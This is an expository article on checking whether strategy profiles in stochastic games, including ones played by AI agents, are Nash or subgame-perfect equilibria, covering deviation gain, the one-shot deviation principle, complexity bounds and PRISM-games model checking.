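# Checking that AI agents with different objectives cannot gain by deviating alone: equilibrium verification in stochastic games and its limits for learned policies

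## Games over time, strategies and the two equilibrium conditions

Equilibrium verification checks whether any agent in a system of agents with different objectives could do better by changing its behaviour while all the others keep theirs. It belongs to formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems from mathematical models, and it takes its concepts from game theory. The agents may be network devices, robots or programs. AI agents that run on large language models are among the newest candidates. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, describe how each such agent acts for a particular principal. For example, a personal finance agent may have access to someone's bank account, a procurement agent may negotiate supply contracts, and a customer-service agent may offer refunds within company policy. These agents will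 share their environments with many other agents and with people.

Suppose a procurement agent and a supplier's sales agent trade every week on a platform that a third company runs. That company has tested the two agents together and likes the result. It would still want assurance that neither owner can gain by changing its own agent's behaviour, because an owner who finds a better behaviour has a reason to switch, and the test results would then no longer apply. To give that assurance, the company needs a model of the environment, a full description of how each agent behaves in it, and a measure of what each owner wants.

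### The model

The standard model is the stochastic game. Parker, in *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking*, traces it to Lloyd Shapley's work in the 1950s, which extended the Markov decision process, a model of one decision-maker facing chance, to several players. In a turn-based stochastic game, a single player controls each state. In a concurrent stochastic game, also called a Markov game, the players choose at the same time without knowing the others' choices, which is usually more realistic for separately owned agents.

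The definition below follows Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems*. A concurrent stochastic game has

- a finite set of players, numbered 1 to n;
- a finite set of states, one of them the initial state s₀;
- for each player i and state s, a finite set of available actions (a player with nothing to decide has only an idle action);
- a transition function δ, where δ(s, a)(s′) is the probability that the next state is s′ when the players choose the joint action a = (a¹, …, aⁿ) in state s;
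- for each player i an objective Xᵢ, which assigns a number to every complete run of the game.

Each player tries to maximize the expected value of its own objective. An objective can be 1 for runs that reach some target state within k steps and 0 for all others, in which case its expected value is the probability of reaching the target in time. It can also be the total reward over k steps. Both have a finite horizon, meaning a fixed limit on the number of steps that count. "Reach the target eventually" has an infinite horizon, which makes much of the theory harder.

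### Strategies and deviation gain

A history is a record of play so far. Kwiatkowska and colleagues include the joint actions, so that h = s₀ a₀ s₁ a₁ … sₜ. *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games* (Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2026) does the same, while *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (Rajasekaran and Vardi, 2026) keeps only the states. The choice matters when two joint actions can lead to the same state, because players who see only states cannot respond to a deviation that the states do not reveal. Under either convention, a sequence counts as a history if some choice of actions produces it with positive probability, even if the players' actual strategies would never produce it.

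A strategy σᵢ for player i gives, for every history, a probability distribution over the actions available to that player in the history's last state. When the strategy is a trained agent's actual behaviour, the usual word is policy. A strategy is memoryless if its choice depends on the last state alone. A strategy profile σ = (σ₁, …, σₙ) has one strategy for each player, and σ₋ᵢ stands for all of them except player i's. The profile fixes the probability of every history:

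$$P^{\sigma}(h)=\prod_{j=0}^{t-1}\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i(h_j)(a_j^i)\Big)\,\delta(s_j,a_j)(s_{j+1})$$

Here hⱼ is the part of h that ends in state sⱼ. The inner product multiplies the players' separate action probabilities, so the players randomise independently. These probabilities determine player i's expected payoff uᵢ(σ), which is the average of Xᵢ over complete runs, weighted by how likely each run is.

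Now let player i change its strategy to some σ′ᵢ while everyone else stays put. This is a unilateral deviation, and the most that player i can add to its expected payoff in this way is its deviation gain:

$$g_i(\sigma)=\sup_{\sigma_i'}\,u_i(\sigma_{-i},\sigma_i')-u_i(\sigma)$$

A strategy that attains the supremum is a best response to σ₋ᵢ. The gain is never negative, because player i can always keep σᵢ. The supremum covers every strategy player i could adopt, including ones with far more memory than σᵢ and ones that training would be unlikely to find. Most of the difficulty of the subject comes from having to account for all of them. Henzinger and Thejaswini summarise a profile by two numbers per player, the payoff from following it and the best payoff from deviating, since these are enough to decide whether it is an equilibrium. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in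 Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) defines a profile's exploitability as the largest gain over all players.

### Equilibrium at the start and after every history

A profile σ is a Nash equilibrium if gᵢ(σ) = 0 for every player i, meaning that no player can raise its expected payoff from the initial state by changing only its own strategy. The condition does not rule out gains by two players who change their strategies together.

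Nash equilibrium also has a well-known weakness in games that unfold over time, because it can rest on threats that are not credible. *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games* (Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard, 2023) gives this as its reason for going beyond Nash equilibrium. Suppose a sales agent names a price once for a good that costs it nothing and is worth 50 to a procurement agent, which then accepts or refuses. The procurement agent's strategy is to refuse any price above 10, and the sales agent asks for 10. Judged from the start of the game, neither can gain by deviating alone. The sales agent would earn nothing by asking for more, and the procurement agent does best to accept a price of 10. But if the sales agent did ask for 30, the procurement agent would forgo a gain of 20 by refusing, so the threat keeps the price down only because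 the sales agent never tests it.

Subgame-perfect equilibrium closes this gap. For a history h, write uᵢ(σ | h) for player i's expected payoff when play starts from h and everyone follows σ from then on, and write gᵢ(σ | h) for the corresponding deviation gain. A profile is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if

$$g_i(\sigma\mid h)=0\quad\text{for every player } i \text{ and every history } h.$$

A player's payoff after a history h includes what the player achieved during h. In Rajasekaran and Vardi's games, where each player wants to reach a goal state, a player whose goal lies somewhere in h has a payoff of 1 whatever happens next, so it cannot gain by deviating. Since the initial state is a history, every subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. The additional conditions for subgame perfection mostly concern off-path histories, which can occur only if some player departs from the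 profile. In the pricing example, the history "the sales agent asks for 30" is off-path, and the profile fails the subgame-perfect condition there.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues state the condition for every state instead of every history. The two versions agree on reachable states if the state records everything that the strategies and objectives depend on, including the time left and any goals already met. A modeller can usually add this information to the state, but doing so makes the set of states larger.

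Exact equilibrium is often too strict a requirement. Rajasekaran and Vardi point out that some games have only equilibria with irrational action probabilities, which a program with finite precision cannot play exactly. A weaker requirement is an ε-equilibrium, a profile in which no player's deviation gain exceeds a stated number ε. Because ε is in units of payoff, it is hard to interpret without knowing what the payoffs measure. Adalat and colleagues use ε = 0.05 where each payoff is the probability of completing a task, so they tolerate a deviation that raises this probability by up to five percentage points.

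When both conditions allow a tolerance ε, the difference between them can be quantified. Suppose that a history has probability 0.01 under a profile, that no player can make it more likely, and that one player could gain 0.5 by deviating once it occurs. This adds only 0.005 to that player's deviation gain measured from the initial state, so the profile may well be a Nash equilibrium up to ε = 0.01. It is not a subgame-perfect equilibrium with the same ε, because there the gain is also measured from that history, where it is the full 0.5.

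### Existence, computation and verification

Three different tasks have similar names: proving that a game has an equilibrium, finding one, and deciding whether a given strategy profile is one.

Adalat and colleagues restate the classical result that a game with finitely many states and actions and a bounded number of steps always has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which each strategy depends only on the current state and the time remaining. The proof works backwards from the last step. At each state the players face a one-shot game whose payoffs are the expected values of continuing, and Nash's theorem guarantees that this game has an equilibrium, possibly a randomised one.

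Much less is certain with an infinite horizon. A 2004 paper described a two-player game in which each player tries to reach a goal, and claimed that it had no Nash equilibrium. According to Rajasekaran and Vardi, a 2014 paper found the argument flawed, and the question is still open. Approximate equilibria are easier to establish, but only for some kinds of game. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026) lists several classes with a "uniform equilibrium payoff", roughly a payoff that near-equilibria can sustain however long play goes on, including all finite two-player games and finite games with perfect information. *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration* (2026) proves that ε-equilibria exist in three-player games where the players choose when to stop. For more than three players, the paper needs an extra condition on how information arrives.

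Knowing that an equilibrium exists is of limited use, because a game can have equilibria but none in which a particular agent succeeds as often as its owner requires. Henzinger and Thejaswini note that it is undecidable whether a game has an equilibrium whose payoffs fall within chosen bounds, even for games with ten players in which play is certain to end. Their algorithm solves an approximate version of the problem in exponential time. It distinguishes games that have such an equilibrium from games that lack even an ε-equilibrium with payoffs near the bounds, and it may give either answer for the games in between.

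Computing an equilibrium means producing a profile. For a finite horizon, the backward argument also provides a method for doing this, called backward induction. A game may have many equilibria, and the method returns the one its selection rule picks. This is useful to someone designing all the agents but of little use to the platform operator, whose two agents came from different owners and have no particular reason to play that profile.

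Given a game and a profile, the operator must decide whether the profile is an equilibrium. Rajasekaran and Vardi call this the verification problem, and Brice and colleagues call it the checking problem. The profile must have a finite description. Rajasekaran and Vardi represent each strategy as a finite-state machine that reads the states of the game one by one and outputs action probabilities with a fixed number of binary digits. Brice and colleagues study turn-based games without chance. They use one machine to describe a set of profiles and ask whether every profile in the set is an equilibrium, which suits a protocol whose specification leaves some choices to whoever implements it.

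*On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (2022) uses "rational verification" for a family of questions about a game's equilibria: whether any exist (Non-emptiness), whether some equilibrium satisfies a specification (E-Nash), and whether all of them do (A-Nash). The term mostly does not refer to checking whether a given profile is an equilibrium. If the answer to A-Nash is yes, the operator knows that the system satisfies the specification provided that the agents are in equilibrium, but still doesn't know whether these two agents are.

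### Two users on one channel

A small game in which two users share a wireless channel illustrates the definitions. It is based on an example from *PRALINE*, a tool for computing Nash equilibria by Romain Brenguier, then at the French verification laboratory LSV. In each time slot, a user transmits or waits, and every attempt to transmit uses energy. In the original, simultaneous transmissions fail. Kwiatkowska and colleagues changed the game so that they succeed with probability q. The version for the model checker PRISM adds an energy limit and has separate success probabilities for lone and simultaneous transmissions.

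In this example, there are two steps, and each user has energy for one transmission. A lone transmission always succeeds. If both users send in the same step, each succeeds with probability q = 0.4. (In the PRISM file, one random draw decides for both users at once, but only the individual probability affects the expected payoffs.) A user's payoff is 1 if its message gets through by the end and 0 if not, so its expected payoff is its probability of success. Changing the objective changes the game and can change which strategies are stable. When Kwiatkowska and colleagues instead have each user maximise the probability of being one of the first to transmit, both send immediately in the equilibrium with the highest total payoff.

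Each user has at most three decisions to make: what to do at step 1, what to do at step 2 if only the other user has sent, and what to do at step 2 if neither has. A user who has already sent can only wait. Without randomisation, each user has eight strategies, which gives 64 profiles, of which three are enough here.

| Situation | Profile A | Profile B | Profile C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | user 1 sends, user 2 waits | both send | user 1 sends, user 2 waits |
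| Step 2, only user 1 has sent | user 2 sends | user 2 sends | user 2 sends |
| Step 2, only user 2 has sent | user 1 sends | user 1 sends | user 1 sends |
| Step 2, neither has sent | both send | both send | user 1 sends, user 2 waits |

Under B the users collide at step 1 and each succeeds with probability 0.4, while under A they take turns and each succeeds with certainty. Play under C is identical to play under A, so watching the users follow their strategies cannot distinguish A from C.

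The difference is in the last row, where both users waited at step 1. Under A and C this history is off-path, and user 1 alone can cause it by waiting at step 1. The row's entry therefore affects the Nash condition only through what user 1 could expect from waiting. The subgame-perfect condition applies to this row directly, for both users. It also applies directly to the third row, although under A or C that history would occur only if both users deviated in the same step.

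## How a given set of strategies is checked for profitable deviations

With eight strategies per user, someone could check profiles A, B and C by trying every alternative, but this soon becomes impossible in larger games. A player with 100 separate decisions between two actions has 2¹⁰⁰ strategies without randomisation, and infinitely many if it can randomise. Rajasekaran and Vardi avoid trying every strategy by working with states instead. They compute what a player gets by following the profile and the most it could get while the other players' strategies stay fixed, then compare the two.

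### One Markov chain for the game and all the strategies

Each strategy is given as a finite automaton with memory states. When the game is in state s and player i's automaton is in memory state mᵢ, the automaton outputs a probability distribution Oᵢ(mᵢ, s) over the player's actions and moves to memory state γᵢ(mᵢ, s). The memory update is deterministic, so anyone who has seen the sequence of game states can work out every automaton's memory state.

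In profile A, user 2 must wait in step 1 but send in step 2 if nobody has sent. The game state is "nobody has sent" both times, so user 2's automaton needs two memory states to tell the steps apart. Every other strategy in the three profiles needs only one.

The next move is to put everything that matters for the future into one combined state x = (s, m, t), where s is the game state, m = (m₁, …, mₙ) lists the automata's memory states, and t is the number of steps taken so far. If all players follow the profile, the combined states form a Markov chain, a system whose present state fixes the probabilities of what comes next. The probability of moving from (s, m, t) to (s′, m′, t + 1) is

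$$\sum_{a}\Big(\prod_{j=1}^{n}O_j(m_j,s)(a^j)\Big)\,\delta(s,a)(s')$$

if m′ is the memory that the update rules produce from m and s, and 0 otherwise.

In Rajasekaran and Vardi's games, player i wants to reach some state in a goal set Gᵢ within H steps. Let wᵢ(x) be the probability that it succeeds from x when everyone follows the profile. This probability is 1 if s is in Gᵢ, and 0 if t = H and s is not in Gᵢ. Otherwise, it is the average of wᵢ over the possible next combined states, weighted by the probabilities above. The calculation starts at the last step, where the values are known, and works back to the initial state, where wᵢ equals the player's expected payoff uᵢ(σ).

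The step counter t ensures that the equations for the probabilities of reaching the goal have exactly one solution, because a chain with a counter can never return to the same combined state. Rajasekaran and Vardi give an example without a counter, in which two non-goal states, x and y, each lead to x or y with probability one half. The equations then require only that the probabilities of reaching the goal from x and from y be equal, so any shared value satisfies them.

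### Freeing one player's choices

To find player i's best deviation, the checker keeps the other automata as they are and lets player i choose any action in each combined state. The result is a Markov decision process. Write bᵢ(x) for the highest probability of success that player i can achieve from x. It has the same values as wᵢ at goal states and at the end of the game, and everywhere else

$$b_i(s,m,t)=\max_{a^i}\ \sum_{a^{-i}}\Big(\prod_{j\neq i}O_j(m_j,s)(a^j)\Big)\sum_{s'}\delta(s,a)(s')\,b_i(s',m',t+1)$$

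Here a⁻ⁱ stands for the other players' actions. Backward induction again gives all the values in one pass. The only change from the previous calculation is that a maximum over player i's actions replaces player i's own probabilities.

This maximum covers every strategy in the definition of deviation gain, including those that randomise or remember the whole history. Neither ability helps player i here, because the combined state already determines the probabilities of everything that can follow each action. A best response can therefore choose a single action for each combined state. Player i can follow it without observing the other automata's memories, since it can compute them from the game states. When the other players' strategies depend only on the game state and the time, a best response can too, which is why Ma (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked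 Separable Markov Games*, can define best-response values using only such strategies.

The deviation gain gᵢ(σ) is bᵢ − wᵢ at the initial combined state, and the profile is a Nash equilibrium if this gain is 0 for every player. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) builds a similar decision process whose value is the deviation gain itself, so no subtraction is needed. For subgame perfection, bᵢ and wᵢ must be equal at every combined state that some history can produce. If a checker also included combinations of game state and memories that no history can produce, it could reject a subgame-perfect profile because the automata would play badly there.

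### Verdicts on the three channel profiles

In the channel game, the two users make six decisions between them. For each decision, the table compares the user's probability of success if it follows the profile with its probability of success if it takes the other action once and then follows the profile again.

| Decision | Profile A | Profile B | Profile C |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1, step 1 | 1 / 0.4 | 0.4 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
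| User 2, step 1 | 1 / 0.4 | 0.4 / 1 | 1 / 0.4 |
| User 1, step 2, neither has sent | 0.4 / 0 | 0.4 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| User 2, step 2, neither has sent | 0.4 / 0 | 0.4 / 0 | 0 / 0.4 |
| User 1, step 2, only user 2 has sent | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| User 2, step 2, only user 1 has sent | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |

Profile A passes both checks. Each user is certain to succeed from the start, so neither could do better, and neither has a reason to switch at any later entry in the game. Kwiatkowska and colleagues found the same pattern in their version of the game, where one user waits for the other to transmit in the two equilibria with the highest total payoff.

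Profile B fails even the weaker check. A user that waits in step 1 lets the other transmit alone, then has the channel to itself in step 2. Waiting raises its probability of success from 0.4 to 1, a deviation gain of 0.6.

Profile C is a Nash equilibrium, since both users again succeed with certainty, but it is not subgame-perfect. If both users have waited in step 1, user 2 waits again under its strategy and gets 0, while sending would give it 0.4. User 2 cannot bring about this situation alone, because user 1 sends in step 1, so the flaw does not add to user 2's deviation gain measured from the start of the game.

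The non-credible part of the profile was a threat in the pricing example, but in profile C it is closer to a promise that user 2 will give way a second time, even though this lowers its own payoff. User 1 neither gains nor loses by relying on the promise, because it is certain to succeed whether it sends in step 1 or step 2. Under profile A, waiting would cut its chance of success to 0.4. If sending in step 1 slightly reduced user 1's payoff and sending in step 2 did not, user 1 would prefer to wait under C, and C would no longer be a Nash equilibrium. Under A, it would still send at once as long as the reduction was less than 0.6.

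### Why one change at a time is enough

The table tests only one-step deviations, in which a player changes a single action and then returns to its strategy. These are enough to verify subgame perfection, because if no player can gain by a one-step deviation after any history, no player can gain by changing several actions either. In *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle*, Ray traces this principle to David Blackwell's 1965 work on dynamic programming. Blackwell studied a single decision-maker, but the result carries over to games because each player faces a single-agent decision problem once the other players' strategies are fixed.

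For a finite horizon the proof is short. If a profile is not subgame-perfect, some player i has bᵢ(x) > wᵢ(x) at a combined state x that a history can produce. Let x be such a state with the largest t. The two values agree at the end of the game, so x comes earlier and player i still has an action to choose there. Because x is as late as possible, bᵢ and wᵢ are equal at every state that can follow it. Player i's strategy is therefore optimal from the next step on, and the shortfall at x must come from the choice made there. The action that attains the maximum in bᵢ(x) is then a profitable one-step deviation. Rajasekaran and Vardi use this argument. The test can also ignore randomised changes, because a randomised choice is worth the average of the actions it mixes, so at least one of those actions does as well.

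With an infinite horizon there may be no latest state, and the one-step test can miss a profitable deviation. Suppose a player may stop at any step and receives 1 if it never stops and 0 otherwise. The strategy "always stop" passes the test, since a player who continues once and then stops still gets 0, but never stopping would give 1. Manea (2016), in *Single-Deviation Principle and Bargaining*, rules out such cases by requiring that events far enough in the future have almost no effect on payoffs. His proof cuts off a supposedly profitable deviation at a step so distant that most of its gain remains, then undoes the changes one step at a time, starting with the last. If no one-step deviation is profitable, undoing a change never lowers the payoff. The player therefore returns to its original strategy without losing anything, which contradicts the claim that the deviation was profitable.

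The principle applies to all histories together and is not a test for Nash equilibrium. Suppose a procurement agent can accept a standing offer worth 0.5 or open negotiations, where it can make a weak move worth 0 or a strong move worth 1. Its strategy is to accept the offer, and to make the weak move if it is ever negotiating. If it changes only its first choice, it opens negotiations, makes the weak move and gets 0. If it changes only the later move, it still accepts the offer and gets 0.5. Changing both gives it 1, so the deviation gain is 0.5 even though neither change alone raises its payoff measured from the start.

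The one-step test finds a flaw here because the strong move is better once negotiations are under way, but it would find the same flaw if the strong move were worth only 0.3. In that case, the agent would do best to take the standing offer, and its strategy would be a Nash equilibrium. To tell the two cases apart, the checker has to find the value of the better continuation and carry it back to the start.

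### How small gains add up

The test often has to allow a small gain at each step, because estimates contain errors and agents rarely play exactly optimally. To see how much total gain this tolerance permits, let dᵢ(h, a) be the one-step gain of action a after history h. This is player i's expected payoff from playing a at h and then returning to its strategy, minus its expected payoff uᵢ(σ | h) from following the strategy throughout.

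Suppose that player i actually plays by another strategy σ′ᵢ, and follow the number uᵢ(σ | h) as the history grows. At the start it is uᵢ(σ), the payoff from the original profile. At the end nothing remains to be decided, so it equals the payoff that player i really receives. When player i takes action a after history h, the expected change in this number is dᵢ(h, a), by definition. Adding the changes over all H steps gives

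$$u_i(\sigma_{-i},\sigma_i')-u_i(\sigma)=\mathbb{E}_{\sigma_{-i},\sigma_i'}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}d_i(h_t,a_t^i)\right]$$

In the first version of the procurement example, the one-step gains are −0.5 for opening negotiations and 1 for the strong move, which sum to the deviation gain of 0.5. The identity is a form of the performance difference lemma from reinforcement learning. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) applies this lemma to a single player facing fixed opponents in a finite-horizon game.

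If every one-step gain is at most ε, the total gain from deviating over H steps is at most Hε. A tolerance of 0.01 over 50 steps therefore permits a total gain of up to 0.5, which could raise a player's chance of success from 40% to 90%. This bound cannot be improved in general. Suppose a player can press a button once in each of 50 steps, each press adds 0.01 to its chance of winning at the end, and its strategy is never to press. A single press gains only 0.01, but pressing at every step gains 0.5. To keep the total gain below 0.05 over 50 steps, a checker that relies on this bound would have to confirm that every one-step gain is below 0.001.

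*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) gives the corresponding identity for games that have no fixed end and count later rewards for less. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, 1/(1 − γ) replaces H, which is again 50 when γ = 0.98.

These identities average over the histories that occur when player i deviates, which the original profile may never produce. Finding only tiny one-step gains in samples of ordinary play therefore does not bound the deviation gain. In the procurement example, the large gain is in the negotiations, which ordinary play never reaches.

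Discounting, like an unlikely history, can make a gain look small from the start of the game. *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2003) contrasts two ways of allowing a tolerance after every history. Roy Radner's 1980 version discounts the gain back to the start of the game, while the paper's own version measures it at the moment of deviation, as the one-step test above does. The paper uses a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2 per round and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3. Both players cooperate until someone defects, then always defect.

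With 101 rounds and a discount factor of 0.95, the only profitable deviation is to defect in the last round. Discounted to the first round, its gain of 1 is worth 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, so the profile satisfies Radner's condition with ε = 0.01. In the last round itself, the gain is still 1, so the profile fails the stricter condition for every ε below 1. The stricter condition is usually more relevant for deployed agents, because an owner who can replace an agent mid-contract will compare payoffs from that point on.

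### What the check costs

Backward induction visits each combined state once and, for the deviator, tries each available action there. Given a list of all the combined states and their transition probabilities, both equilibrium checks take time polynomial in the size of the list. But the list can be enormously longer than the description of the game and the strategies.

Take a game with 1,000 states, five agents whose automata have 100 memory states each, and 100 steps. The automata have only 500 memory states in total, which would fit in a modest file. But the memories can occur in any combination, so the number of combined states is

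$$1{,}000\times100^5\times100=10^{15}$$

Storing one eight-byte number for each combination would take eight petabytes. A sixth agent of the same kind would multiply the total by 100. The horizon also contributes, because adding one digit to its binary description can double the number of steps. In a particular game, histories may produce only a small fraction of these combinations, but a worst-case analysis must allow for all of them.

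Rajasekaran and Vardi measure the difficulty of checking relative to the size of the compact description. They prove that checking subgame perfection is in PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the input, however long it takes. Checking Nash equilibrium is EXPTIME-complete, so it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time, and no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it in all cases. Every problem in PSPACE is also in EXPTIME, and researchers generally expect PSPACE to be the smaller class, so subgame perfection is thought to be easier to check even though it is the stricter condition.

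#### Subgame perfection in polynomial memory

The algorithm for subgame perfection searches for a profitable deviation. By the one-step principle, it only needs to find a player, a combined state that some history can produce, and a single action that would be better for that player in that state. It guesses these and generates the history one state at a time, storing only the current combined state and the next one. This takes little memory, since 50 bits are enough to identify one of 10¹⁵ combined states. A classical theorem converts any such guessing algorithm into one that searches systematically and still uses polynomial memory.

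The algorithm then compares player i's probability of success with and without the change. Both probabilities come from systems of linear equations with one equation per combined state, which is far too many to store. But methods originally designed for parallel computers can solve N linear equations with working memory that grows only with (log N)². For N = 10¹⁵, that is about 2,500, up to a constant factor. These methods use the equations many times, so the algorithm recomputes each coefficient from the game and the automata whenever it needs one. It computes the two probabilities one binary digit at a time and compares them as it goes.

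The last part needs care because the probabilities may have exponentially many digits and may differ only in late ones. Rajasekaran and Vardi prove that the number of digits is at most exponential, so a counter that records the current position fits in polynomial memory. The algorithm saves memory by repeatedly recomputing the same values, and it may still take exponential time, so its value is mainly theoretical. They do not prove that the problem is among the hardest in PSPACE, so it might be easier still.

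#### Why the Nash check is harder

To check a Nash equilibrium, it is enough to build the deviator's full decision process and solve it, which takes exponential time. Rajasekaran and Vardi note that this upper bound had long been something of a folk theorem, and they supply the numerical details. Their main new result for Nash equilibrium is a proof that no algorithm is fundamentally faster in the worst case.

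The proof starts from a problem already known to be EXPTIME-hard, deciding whether an alternating Turing machine accepts an empty tape using at most n cells. Unlike an ordinary Turing machine, which carries out one computation, an alternating machine can branch. At some branchings at least one continuation must lead to acceptance, and at others all of them must. The proof turns any such machine into a game with n + 1 players and a strategy profile for those players.

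Each of the first n players stores the content of one tape cell in its automaton's memory, and together they simulate the machine. These n players always receive a payoff of 1, so none of them can gain by deviating. The simulation picks a continuation at random when all continuations must accept, and the last player picks when one accepting continuation is enough. At the start, the last player can decline the simulation and take an outside option, which brings it to its goal with probability just below 1. Under the given profile, it takes the outside option.

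If the machine accepts, the last player could start the simulation, always pick the right continuation, and reach its goal with certainty, so the profile is not a Nash equilibrium. If the machine does not accept, every way of picking continuations fails on at least one branch, which the random choices will sometimes reach. The outside option is just good enough to beat this, so the profile is a Nash equilibrium. A checker that could quickly decide whether the last player has a profitable deviation could therefore also quickly decide whether the machine accepts. The players never move at the same time, so simultaneous moves are not the source of the difficulty.

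The same game shows why subgame perfection is easier to check. If the last player's strategy contains a bad choice anywhere in the simulation, the checker can reject the profile by finding a single better action there, without determining whether the machine accepts. If all the choices in the simulation are optimal, the checker can compute the simulation's value by evaluating the strategy as given. Only the Nash check must compute the value of optimal play in a part of the game where the profile may prescribe bad play. Rajasekaran and Vardi describe the difference as one between parallel and sequential steps. They also point out that checking a Nash equilibrium is, in the worst case, as hard as computing a subgame-perfect equilibrium by backward induction.

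The hardness result depends on checking for an exact equilibrium. When the machine accepts, the last player's gain from deviating is 0.25 raised to the power F − 1, where F is the number of states in a full play. For a tape of ten cells with ten possible contents each, the construction sets F to about 6 × 10¹⁴. A checker with any practical tolerance would pass the profile whether or not the machine accepts. The proof therefore does not show how hard it is to decide whether a profile is a Nash equilibrium up to, say, ε = 0.01.

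### What the results assume

The complexity results hold for players who each want to reach a goal state. Backward induction works just as well for total rewards, since each step adds its reward to the value of what follows. Rajasekaran and Vardi deliberately chose simple goals, because if the goals were formulas in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, evaluating them could take more computation than the rest of the check.

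They also limit how many players can act in any one state. Without this limit, the table of transition probabilities may be exponentially large, because k players with two actions each have 2ᵏ joint actions. The algorithms still work, but a bound relative to the table's size is less informative when the table is that large. The horizon must be finite, and it is an open question whether subgame perfection remains easier to check when the horizon is infinite.

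All probabilities must have a fixed number of binary digits, which can matter even in very simple games. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each action with probability one third, which has no finite binary expansion. With three binary digits, a player might use 0.375 for rock, 0.375 for paper and 0.25 for scissors. If a win counts 1 and a loss −1, an opponent who always plays paper then expects 0.125 per game, compared with 0 for playing the same mixture. An exact check correctly rejects the rounded profile. More digits make the gain smaller but never remove it, so in such games a profile can pass only if the check allows a tolerance.

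Finally, the automata must update their memories deterministically. An AI agent that writes itself notes by random sampling and reads them later violates this condition. Separately, a neural network's memory is usually far too large to list. With random updates, a player can no longer work out what the other agents remember from the game states. If every player can see the others' memories, the analysis still works. If not, the deviating player can infer only a probability distribution over combined states from the history, and must choose its actions without knowing which state it is in. Rajasekaran and Vardi leave that case to future work.

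## How a model checker computes equilibria, and at what cost

The check described so far needs a strategy profile as input, but PRISM-games, an extension of the model checker PRISM, computes one from the game alone. A model checker is a program that builds all the reachable states of a model and decides whether the model satisfies a given formula. *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2018) added formulas about equilibria to the tool's language.

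### The model and the query

A PRISM-games model consists of modules, whose variables take finitely many values. Each player controls one or more modules, and modules without a player can represent the environment. A module changes its variables through commands, which consist of action labels, a condition and a probabilistic update. In the channel game, user 1's module might contain these two:

```
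[send1, wait2] energy1=1 -> (sent1'=true) & (energy1'=0);
[send1, send2] energy1=1 -> 0.4:(sent1'=true)&(energy1'=0) + 0.6:(energy1'=0);
```

The labels include both users' actions, so the result of sending can depend on what the other user does in the same step. The model must also specify every probability exactly, but *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* relaxes this requirement.

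Queries are formulas of rPATL, short for probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic with rewards. Its older formulas are zero-sum. For example, ⟨⟨robot₁⟩⟩P≥0.99[F goal₁] is true if robot 1 has a strategy that eventually takes it to its goal with probability at least 0.99, whatever the other players do. An equilibrium formula gives each of two sides its own objective and puts a bound on the sum:

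$$\langle\langle user_1{:}user_2\rangle\rangle_{\max\geq 2}\,\big(\mathrm{P}[\mathrm{F}^{\leq 2}\,sent_1]+\mathrm{P}[\mathrm{F}^{\leq 2}\,sent_2]\big)$$

This is true if the game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium, chosen for its high total payoff, in which the two users' probabilities of success within two steps add up to at least 2. Both messages are then certain to get through. Replacing "≥ 2" with "=?" makes the tool compute the total instead, and a version with "min" handles quantities to be minimized, such as expected delay.

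In the channel game, the formula is true because of profile A. It stays true even if the deployed users follow profile B, where each succeeds with probability 0.4, because the formula describes only the game and not the users' deployed strategies. Kwiatkowska and colleagues explain a similar formula as meaning that the players "send their packets with probability 1", but this holds only if both players adopt the equilibrium.

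PRISM-games can export the strategies it computes, so an operator who controls both agents can install them. Otherwise, the operator can recommend them to the agents' owners. If both owners accept the same equilibrium, neither gains by deviating alone. The channel game shows why it must be the same one. It has a second equilibrium that mirrors profile A, with user 2 sending first. If each user follows the equilibrium in which it goes first, both send at once and each succeeds with probability 0.4.

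### A one-shot game in every state

For objectives with a deadline, the tool uses backward induction, solving a one-shot game for each state and each number of remaining steps. In the channel game, if neither user has sent before the last step, both should send, which gives each 0.4. This value then goes into the bottom-right cell of the one-shot game for step 1:

| | User 2 sends | User 2 waits |
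|---|---|---|
| User 1 sends | 0.4, 0.4 | 1, 1 |
| User 1 waits | 1, 1 | 0.4, 0.4 |

This game has three equilibria. In two of them, one user sends while the other waits, for a total of 2. In the third, each user sends with probability one half and succeeds with probability 0.7, for a total of 1.4. The tool keeps an equilibrium with the highest total. If several tie, it takes the one best for player 1.

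Kwiatkowska and colleagues find the highest total by computing all the equilibria of the one-shot game. A pair of mixed strategies is an equilibrium exactly when every action either has probability zero or is a best response. They pass this condition to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. Each time the solver finds an equilibrium, the tool adds a constraint that excludes it and runs the solver again, until no solution remains. Zero-sum queries are much easier because linear programming gives the value of a zero-sum one-shot game directly.

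Once one player's objective can no longer change, for instance because that player has reached its goal, the tool simplifies the rest of the game to a Markov decision process in which both players act for the one whose outcome is undecided. This is consistent with equilibrium, since the finished player has nothing more to gain or lose. But it is the most favourable assumption possible for the other player, and a deployed agent with no further stake might do nothing or obstruct that player.

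### When the best choice at each step gives a poor total

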